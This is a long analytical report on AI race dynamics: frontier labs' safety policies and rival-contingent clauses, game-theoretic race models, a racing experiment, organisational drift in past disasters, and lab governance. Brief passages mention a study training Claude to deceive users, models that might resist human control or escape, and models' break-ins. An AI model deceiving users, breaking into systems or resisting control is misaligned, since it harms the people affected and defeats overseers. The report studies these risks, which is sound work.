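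Amodei's argument is about society's interests, and he may well mean it. But a calculation based on the company's own interests also recommends joining, so the decision to join does not reveal which calculation a company has used. The two give different answers when caution would make the company lose its lead. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders could test such a promise only if the company said in advance what evidence would lead it to stop.

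### Influence, research and the cost of delay

The simple inequality leaves out a careful company's effect on its rivals. Suppose its example and its research make a future led by someone else safer by i. Joining then lowers the total risk if

q(r_other − r_self) + (1 − q)i > d

If i is 2 points, the newcomer with a 25 per cent chance of leading gains another 1.5 points, which is more than it gains from its chance of leading. Therefore, influence may be the best reason to join for a company that probably won't lead. Amodei thinks a company can have some influence even when it is behind.

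There is some evidence that Anthropic's safety commitments influence its competitors. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published safety frameworks within nine months of Anthropic's first one, although the British government was also asking companies for such policies in the autumn of 2023. OpenAI also quickly matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators.

But Anthropic's influence can also work against safety. After the company dropped its pledge to pause, Mowshowitz asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Anthropic's influence on the law is also mixed. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that the company had pushed for transparency laws and controls on chip exports. In October a draft bill leaked from the company. Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the bill was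 not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

Another reply is that safety researchers need frontier models to study. In 2023 Hubinger was training a version of Claude to deceive its users, to test whether standard methods would remove the deception. Amodei compares alignment work on earlier, weaker models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

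This shows that safety researchers need access to frontier models, but not that they have to work for a company racing to build the next one. Governments could require developers to give them access, and a company could study its current models for longer before training stronger ones. The comparison with bacteria also weakens the case for having hurried in the early years. If people learned little from safety research on weak models, developers who brought strong models forward gave up time that would have been useful later, once there were models worth studying.

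The most serious reply is that people who might have lived will die during a delay. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths. But with more than 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point saves over 80 million lives on average. On these figures, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points, even without counting future generations.

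By that standard, Amodei's beliefs favour a slower pace, and he now says so. Musk replied that Amodei was right. Altman also agreed, writing that AI development need not stop but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to The New Indian Express' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reported that OpenAI said nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without people in charge, until they can do it safely.

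The calculation assumes that the whole field waits and uses the time well. A company that waits alone may fall behind. Suppose a pause cuts the careful developer's chance of leading in the earlier example from 25 to 10 per cent. That removes 0.75 points of its 1.25-point gain. To make up for this, the pause would have to halve the risk from the developer's own AI, from 15 to 7.5 per cent, or slow everyone else down.

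Amodei's plan therefore relies on coordination. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of development, though some agreements would need government help to be legal. He also wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips so that China does not pull ahead during a slowdown (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). In October, thezvi concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would not slow down alone. A month later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

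### How the argument entered safety policies

If rivals' behaviour determines how much good a precaution does, a developer may want its promises to depend on what rivals do. OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it.

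The clause covers both misuse and accidents. It makes some sense for misuse, because OpenAI's refusal will stop few attacks if a would-be attacker can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model. It makes much less sense for accidents, because a rival's carelessness does not make OpenAI's own model any safer. If two uncontrolled models each have an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping and causing a disaster, the overall chance of a disaster is about 2 per cent.

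It could also help lower standards across the industry. One careless release by a rival would allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards a little, and other developers could then cite OpenAI to justify doing the same. OpenAI must still keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's, which limits how far it can weaken them, and it must announce the change, which would at least let outsiders object. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

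In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The next month it published early guidelines for safety cases, which *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described as a goal OpenAI was still working towards. A safety case would have to show that a particular training run is safe, so a company could not make one by pointing to a rival's recklessness.

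Anthropic revised its policy more thoroughly. Before February 2026, it promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* cites protection against model theft by very capable attackers as one measure that has become a recommendation to the industry. GovAI's first reaction was rather negative, though it stressed that Anthropic was not lowering any protection already in place.

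Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses the argument for joining to explain the change. It says that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful companies could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

The policy still contains some promises about rivals. If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a model that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If every competitor near that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as careful as they are. If a rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it, but will not necessarily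 delay to do so.

None of these promises requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when competition puts the most pressure on a company to cut corners. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it has not committed to doing so.

Anthropic limits how it can use the argument. If it decides to go ahead partly because other companies' models make its own contribution to the danger relatively small, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If that reasoning plays a major role, the board and a separate trust that oversees the company's public purpose must both approve. These rules create a record that critics can examine, although the company may black out parts of the published version.

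Google DeepMind has taken a similar position. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The table compares the three companies.

| Developer | Main revisions in 2025 and 2026 | How rivals' conduct matters |
|---|---|---|
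| OpenAI | Cut four risk levels to two and added the clause on rivals (April 2025); announced a rewrite (August 2026) | May loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic | Stopped requiring third-level security to withstand sophisticated insiders (May 2025); dropped its pledge to pause (February 2026) | Promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards |
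| Google DeepMind | Added risks from manipulative models and expanded its approach to models that might resist human control (September 2025) | May make its own measures depend on whether others adopt similar ones |

OpenAI's clause allows it to do less when a rival is careless, while Anthropic's promises require it to do more when rivals are careful or far behind. The difference may be small in practice, because neither company has promised to wait when a careless rival is close behind.

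Promises of this kind also depend on knowing what competitors are doing, which Anthropic admits it often won't know. It promises to delay when it is ahead only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up. AI companies keep their unreleased models secret, so such evidence will be rare, and Anthropic is free to continue whenever it is unsure. It could have reversed the burden of proof by promising to wait unless it had clear evidence that a careless rival was about to overtake it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company plans to propose policies on the pace of AI development by mid-January, where it could say who should bear that burden.

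## Does falling behind a rival make people less careful?

OpenAI and Anthropic both allow themselves to continue development when a careless rival is close behind. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early mathematical model of that situation in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016).

Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

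Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, so all n teams choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut makes success less likely by ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

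se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, everyone chooses complete safety. A larger μ makes the race safer because differences in capability matter more and a team gains less by skimping on precautions. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
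| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this model, more teams, more enmity and more knowledge all raise the danger. If a team knows only its own capability, it takes fewer precautions the weaker it is. With two teams and an enmity level (e) of 1, it chooses a safety level of half its capability. When all capabilities are public, the winner's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, so the danger comes from a close race, whichever team is ahead. At e = 1, a team that leads by 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.8, and one that leads by 0.1 chooses 0.1.

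Extra teams can also make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability and μ is 10, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

In this model the highest score always wins, which is unrealistic for research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead assumes that a higher score improves a state's odds without guaranteeing victory. When capabilities become public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety drastically. Making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only if a small lead nearly decides the race. Misjudging a rival can also be dangerous. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing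 for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

Not every model predicts that the trailing side will gamble. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a state that trails a moderately hostile rival uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

### Racing for a prize that is worth less than nothing

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or surpass people across a wide range of mental tasks. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

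Dziuda argues in UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm may as well try to win the race, because a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it took part. Suppose that winning would earn a firm $20 billion if there is no catastrophe, that a catastrophe would cost it $100 billion, and that the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent whoever wins. Winning is then worth minus $16 billion on average and losing minus $30 billion, so the firm is $14 billion better off winning. Doubling the cost of a catastrophe to $200 billion lowers both figures by $30 billion, so the difference is still $14 billion.

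*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses this point to challenge standard investment theory, which advises firms to wait when mistakes are costly. That advice assumes that a firm can lose only what it has invested. Waiting doesn't give that protection to a firm that expects to be harmed by a catastrophe even if a rival causes it. People who say that others will build the technology anyway often believe they are safer than their rivals, but a firm can reason this way without that belief.

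The 2026 model also changes the policy advice. In the model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but when the number of firms is below the critical number, it also makes the race safer, because firms put some of the extra resources into safety. If a firm can credibly commit to going slower, its rivals slow down too. Firms may therefore sincerely want rules that bind all of them, even while they race.

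Theorists still disagree about basic questions, such as whether more competitors or more secrecy makes a race safer. Polborn (2025) found that the danger arises once there are two competitors and that adding more reduces recklessness. Secrecy makes the race safer in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, as summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. These results depend on what each model assumes about how competitors respond to one another, so it helps to observe how people compete.

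### The experiment

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) matched online participants in pairs. Each participant played a company in a race for "technological supremacy"; the instructions did not mention AI. In every round, each player chose either to develop safely and move one step or to develop unsafely and move 1.5 steps, without seeing the other's choice. Players also earned money each round, in units worth two pence.

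| Your move | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. The winner then faced a possible setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, and this was multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe. Losers kept their round earnings and faced no setback, however often they had played unsafe.

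Here is an invented race from the 60 per cent group.

| Round | Anna | Ben | Anna's steps so far | Ben's steps so far | Anna's earnings | Ben's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2.5 | 3 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 4 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 5.5 | 5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 7 | 6.5 | 9.4 | 7.6 |

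If the race ends there, Anna wins and holds 109.4 units, and Ben keeps 7.6. Anna played unsafe in four rounds out of five, so she has a 48 per cent chance of losing all her units, and her expected earnings are about 57 units.

Had Ben played unsafe in the last round, he and Anna would have tied with 59 units each, including half the prize, and each would have faced a 48 per cent chance of a setback. Ben's expected earnings would have been about 31 units, four times what he got for being careful. If the maximum risk had been 90 per cent, he could still have expected about 17 units. A higher risk makes playing unsafe less rewarding for Ben, but he still does better by playing unsafe if Anna does.

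### What the players did

The main analysis covered 338 people and their choices from the second round onwards. The last two columns below show each player's expected earnings over a race of average length if both played the same way throughout.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Both always unsafe | Both always safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 61 units | 59 units |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 27 units | 59 units |
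| 90% | 136 | 56% | 7 units | 59 units |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but the two groups behaved almost identically. They also expected people's taste for risk to affect how often they played unsafe. They measured this taste by having everyone choose among six coin-flip gambles, from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. The choice of gamble did not predict how people raced.

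The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing the first results. It played unsafe somewhat more often, and the difference was barely statistically significant. But the groups took part at different times and differed in other ways. For example, the 10 per cent group was 69 per cent South African, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. Once the analysis adjusted for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

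The players also behaved very differently from the calculating competitors that theory assumes. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Are More Diverse* that in a model where people copy the strategies that earn most, unsafe play drops from 98 to 2 per cent as the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han brought this model close to their data only by making the copying respond very weakly to earnings.

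After finding no support for either hypothesis, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to play unsafe after their rival had. For a player who had just played safe in a level race, a rival's unsafe move had a coefficient of 0.607, which multiplies the odds of playing unsafe by about 1.8. A player otherwise equally likely to choose either move would then play unsafe about 65 per cent of the time.

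The effect was smaller in the type of statistical model registered in advance, where the odds rose by about a third and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. That model gives each pair its own overall tendency to play unsafe. This may hide some of the rival's influence, because randomly matched strangers could develop a shared tendency by reacting to each other.

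The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, a player's odds of playing unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. That result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out each player's first move. Among people who had just played unsafe, the estimates suggest that leaders took slightly more risk. When the analysis did not separate these situations, a player's position in the race made no clear difference.

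The rules of the game may hide a real effect of falling behind. A player can get ahead only by playing unsafe more often than the rival, and a lead of one step takes two extra unsafe moves. The leaders therefore include many of the boldest players, who might have kept taking risks whatever their position. For the same reason, we can conclude little from Pham and colleagues' finding, in a reanalysis of the data, that winners played unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

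Fernández Domingos and Han cite several earlier contest experiments in which people took greater risks when they had little chance of winning, though in others the effect depended on the rules and on who was playing.

### Would executives play the same way?

The participants were 28 years old on average and played for a bonus of at most £5. An executive has far more to lose, has advisers, and answers to a board. Nobody has run this game with people who make release decisions at AI companies. Language models are poor substitutes because their play varies so much between models. Pham and colleagues found that in the first five rounds people played unsafe 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano and 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

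A reckless player in the game could also ruin only themselves. An AI developer passes much of the harm to other people, so it has less reason to be careful than the players had. On the other hand, players who came second were exempt from the risk, while a firm that came second would still be exposed to a worldwide catastrophe. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, this exemption made losing better than winning. Against a rival who always played unsafe, someone who played safe once and unsafe thereafter would stay half a step behind and keep about 17 units on average, while the winner could expect about 12.

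Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition made anyone less careful. Unsafe moves earned more in every round, and some people may have chosen them for that reason alone. The experiment also can't prove that a rival's move caused the player's next move, because each choice also depended on what had happened earlier in the race. In a better test, a computer would play the rival and choose its moves at random, and another group would race alone against the clock.

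Even so, the main pattern is easy to recognise in the AI industry, where OpenAI's clause on careless rivals allows the same kind of response. Imitation can also favour safety, as when Altman matched Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators. But AI companies see much less of each other's behaviour than the players did. They see a rival's release, but often learn only later, if at all, how long the rival spent testing it. A firm that wrongly assumes a rival cut its testing may then cut its own.

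### Raising the alarm or changing the race

Warnings, expert reports and better forecasts all work by changing how dangerous a firm thinks its technology is. The players didn't need these, because the screen showed them their own risk in every round. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent still didn't change how often they played unsafe.

Information about risk could matter more when the risk is lower. The 10 per cent group may have played differently because its risk was small, and published guesses about the chance of an AI disaster, mostly between 10 and 25 per cent, fall in the wide gap between that group's risk and the next level tested. A developer that believes its risk is negligible might also act differently if it learned otherwise. But the experiment gives a reason to doubt that a firm that already thinks its work is dangerous will slow down when it learns that the work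 is even more dangerous.

The game's payoffs may explain this. Suppose a player faces a rival who always plays unsafe, and must choose one kind of move for the whole race. The table shows the player's expected earnings, with the payments for each round left unchanged.

| Conditions | Always safe | Always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Original game, 60% maximum risk | 5.4 units | 27.2 units |
| Maximum risk raised to 90% | 5.4 units | 6.8 units |
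| 60% maximum risk, but unsafe moves gain no extra speed | 55.4 units | 27.2 units |

Raising the risk greatly reduces the payoff from recklessness, but recklessness is still the better choice because a safe player has no chance of winning the prize. Removing the extra speed that recklessness gives makes the payoff from playing safe twice as large as the payoff from recklessness, even without raising the risk. In the AI industry, the prize corresponds to the customers and investors that a leading developer attracts.

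Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled a rule under which a regulator makes any firm it catches neglecting safety develop more slowly than a careful firm, so a firm that cuts corners can lose the race. Some firms in the model first find out how good the regulator is, and are careful only if it is likely to catch them. The rule also has to cover every serious competitor. If it slowed firms in one country while a reckless rival abroad kept its speed, the regulated firms would be in the position of the safe player in the table's first row.

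## How do a lab's organisation and ownership affect its safety decisions?

Each player in the race experiment decided alone and could see the risk on the screen. In an AI company, many people contribute to a release decision, and those who know most about a danger rarely have the final say. Sociologists who study disasters have found that organisations like this can take enormous risks without anyone choosing to.

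### The Challenger launch

On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers from Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued in a teleconference with NASA against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared that the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints, could fail in the below-freezing temperatures forecast. Managers overruled them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

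Vaughan concluded that the people who approved the Challenger launch sincerely believed it was safe, and had not knowingly put the schedule ahead of the crew. They were competent and experienced, and engineers had openly documented damage to the O-rings on earlier flights.

Over those years, NASA and Thiokol changed how they interpreted the damage. The design allowed for no erosion, so the first eroded seal was a warning. But the shuttle returned safely, and engineers concluded that the seals could tolerate some erosion, which each later safe return seemed to confirm.

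Barkett and colleagues trace this kind of drift to four causes: production pressure, false assurance from past success, information lost inside the organisation, and weakened outside oversight. At NASA, pressure to fly gradually shifted the burden of proof from showing that a launch was safe to showing that it was unsafe. By 1986, that burden fell on anyone who wanted to stop a launch, and the Thiokol engineers could not meet it overnight.

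Requiring engineers to prove that a launch is dangerous, instead of proving that it is safe, can matter more than any decline in people's concern for safety. Suppose managers review ten launches, and the evidence shows that three are safe and one is dangerous but leaves six in doubt. Managers would approve only three if engineers had to prove a launch safe, but nine if engineers had to prove a launch dangerous to stop it.

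Past success made the engineers' task harder, though it was weaker evidence than it seemed. Shuttles had flown 24 times before Challenger's last flight, but none had launched in such cold. Even if every flight had carried a 4 per cent chance of disaster, there would have been a 38 per cent chance of all 24 returning safely. Someone who at first thought a 4 per cent risk and zero risk equally likely should, after 24 safe flights, still have put a 27 per cent probability on the higher figure.

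Vaughan's account still doesn't rule out self-interest. Careers and budgets depended on the launch schedule, and a manager who wants to launch will be more easily convinced by weak reassurance.

### Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX

Dividing up work and sending reports through a hierarchy can cause information to get lost even when nobody hides it. Vaughan called this structural secrecy. In the years before the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's operators worked around small faults informally, usually without reporting them. When a relief valve stuck open in March 1979, their instruments gave contradictory readings and they misunderstood what was happening inside the reactor. Barkett and colleagues argue that people in the system had the necessary information, but that it never reached anyone with the authority and knowledge to act on it.

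The Boeing 737 MAX shows how outside oversight can weaken. After Airbus announced a more efficient rival, Boeing chose to modify its existing 737 rather than design a new aircraft. This was faster and cheaper, and it spared airlines expensive simulator training. The modified plane's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down in rare situations. During development, engineers gave MCAS more power over the plane and made it depend on a single sensor, and each change was judged acceptable. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and two planes crashed, killing 346 people.

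The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to catch such faults, but Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf did much of the safety analysis. After decades of mostly successful cooperation, the FAA trusted Boeing instead of checking its work. When the FAA's own engineers raised concerns, their managers overruled them.

Boeing fits the theory less well than NASA does. It knew from the start that avoiding simulator training would save its customers money, and in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of them. If the admission is accurate, some people at Boeing deliberately hid a problem, while others may have drifted into unsafe decisions, sincerely thinking each change was safe.

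### Does the pattern fit AI companies?

Barkett and colleagues believe that all four causes are present in AI labs, though they acknowledge that the public record can't prove it.

The evidence on production pressure is mixed. OpenAI set the GPT-4o launch date before testing began, so anyone who wanted more time had to argue for a delay. But when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, it required evidence that the model was safe before release.

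A lab's own tests could easily give it false confidence, because a test can only find the kinds of fault its designers thought to look for. If a model passes and no disaster follows its release, the developer may conclude that the model was safe and the tests were good. OpenAI may have made this kind of mistake when it trusted sealed test environments before July 2026.

Outsiders can see very little of how information moves inside a lab. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July, but OpenAI said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even a confirmed reorganisation would be hard to interpret, because specialists who work inside product teams hear about problems sooner but may also report to a manager who has a launch date to meet.

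The comparison with Boeing fits in one respect, because AI developers write their own safety frameworks, run the tests and judge the results. But the FAA could legally refuse to certify an aircraft, even though it let that check weaken, while American AI developers have never faced an equivalent check. Outside scrutiny of them grew in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic began admitting independent evaluators. Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, warned in the Los Angeles Times that evaluators whom a company employs or hires are vulnerable to pressure from it.

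The three disasters also can't show how often such drift ends badly. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which happens only after a disaster, so an organisation with the same habits that happened to avoid disaster would have been left out. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the pattern in every industry it covered, from rail to healthcare. But those studies applied Vaughan's idea, so most of the researchers were presumably looking for the pattern.

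One proposed test is to look at what prompts a lab to change its safety policy. A lab that is learning should change its policy when it gets new information about safety, whereas a lab that is drifting should loosen it under pressure from a competitor. The record of revisions supports both readings. OpenAI's clause on careless rivals and Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause look like drift, while the tighter controls after the Hugging Face break-in look like learning.

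However, it is hard to tell drift from calculation with this test. Anthropic announced that it was dropping the pledge and explained why. People who openly weigh a safety promise against the drawbacks of keeping it still notice that they are giving something up. A lab's internal records would be better evidence of drift if they showed staff treating some odd behaviour by a model as cause for alarm one year and as routine the next.

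AI developers also know far more about such dangers than NASA or Boeing did, and some of them publish research on how AI could go wrong. Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough when safety staff report to the managers responsible for launches. They want safety staff to have the authority to stop a release even if those managers object. Whether safety staff have that authority in practice depends on who controls the company.

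### Who can stop a release?

OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, has had the power to appoint and remove those directors since October 2025. Senior managers make ordinary release decisions, but the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can block a release, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli*.

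Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback, joined that committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. This is unusually blunt for an incoming director and suggests that OpenAI was not looking for someone who would approve everything. But Christiano had previously worked at OpenAI and was a trustee at Anthropic in 2023. Few people know enough to judge a frontier model, and many of them have worked for the companies they might later oversee.

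Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it divides control between its founders and a trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust's five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects four of the seven directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its share sale, the seven founders would together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use that block, so any four can decide how it is voted.

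The trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to persuade the directors it elected, or replace them with others who would act. All four of those directors would need to agree, because if one sided with the other three board members, the rest would be outvoted. This could work in a dispute over a training run that lasts for months, but it would probably be too slow to stop a release planned for next week.

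The trust's power may also be less secure than it looks. Anthropic's employees hold special shares that let them vote on a few matters, mostly in proportion to how much of their stock they have pledged to charity. On thezvi's reading of the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the trust's chair, Neil Shah, comes from global health, and that the board's safety and risk committee consists of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. They may be good at asking hard questions about risk, but they will need others to check the technical answers.

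Stock exchange rules normally require a listed company to have an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, sits on its nominating committee, so a manager helps choose some of the people who supervise management.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary listed company, and has no comparable trust or foundation above it. Alphabet's managers can therefore stop a DeepMind release, and Alphabet's board can overrule them. Shareholders elect that board, but Google's two founders have long held just over half of the votes. DeepMind spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and Google ended the talks in 2021.

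| Developer | Who can stop a release | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Senior managers, or the foundation's safety committee | The foundation's board, which answers to no shareholders |
| Anthropic | Senior managers, or the board | The trust elects four directors, and the founders control the vote for the other three |
| Google DeepMind | Managers at DeepMind and Alphabet, or Alphabet's board | Alphabet's shareholders, with its founders holding most of the votes |

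In all three companies, ordinary investors lack the votes to force a release. Unlike the third, OpenAI and Anthropic give formal power to people whose job is to consider the public. But a duty to balance several interests does not specify how much weight directors must give each. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over how directors balance those interests, so a non-shareholder harmed by a model could not sue them for giving safety too little weight.

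The record of 2026 does not clearly favour one structure. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training. Google disclosed its model's break-ins late, but Meta, another listed company whose founder controls the votes, had disclosed its own model's break-ins more than a month earlier. There are too few companies, with too many other differences between them, to tell how much structure contributed to these decisions.

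### Shares and the stock market

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that it had lost confidence in him. The directors had the formal power to dismiss him and no legal duty to increase profits. Altman returned five days later, after a campaign by Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable shares (TIME, *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*). Two of the directors who had voted against him resigned.

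Some employees may have backed Altman out of loyalty or because the board had explained itself so badly, and the dispute wasn't about a particular release. But it showed that a board with the legal right to act can still be forced to back down, because a company is worth very little without its staff and investors.

Anthropic's chief lawyer, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that turmoil like OpenAI's could not happen at Anthropic. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic as it designed the trust, replied "Yes, I think we could" when asked whether something similar could happen there, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The trust elected only one of Anthropic's five directors at the time, and it has gained formal power since. But the company's staff have also gained shares that they can sell on a stock exchange.

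Anthropic's seven founders each owned between 241 and 245 million shares at the end of September 2026, or about 1.7 billion altogether, according to the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offer price of $83, these were worth $141 billion, so a delay that lowered the price by a tenth would have cost the founders about $14 billion.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give 80 per cent of their equity to charity. If the pledge covers their Anthropic shares, each founder would keep about $4 billion. A person that rich might hardly notice losing a tenth of that, but a founder who plans to do good with the other 80 per cent still has a reason to care about the share price. An employee with $1 million in shares who hopes to buy a house may care even more.

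Most existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days before selling, and the founders up to a year, according to The Tech Portal. Other employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day. Anthropic's staff will therefore still own most of their shares when the company reviews its training delay in January. They would gain little from a rushed release that raised the share price for a few weeks. But if they thought a longer delay would lose customers permanently, they could expect their shares to be worth less by the time they could sell.

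A listed company also has to report to its shareholders regularly, so a weak quarter quickly becomes public. Anthropic has tried to lower investors' expectations by warning in its filing that it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, and that its decisions might conflict with shareholders' financial interests. This makes it harder for investors to claim later that the company misled them. But they can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to pay its staff in shares.

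OpenAI is still private. When it announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a listing, it said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not rush to list until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026).

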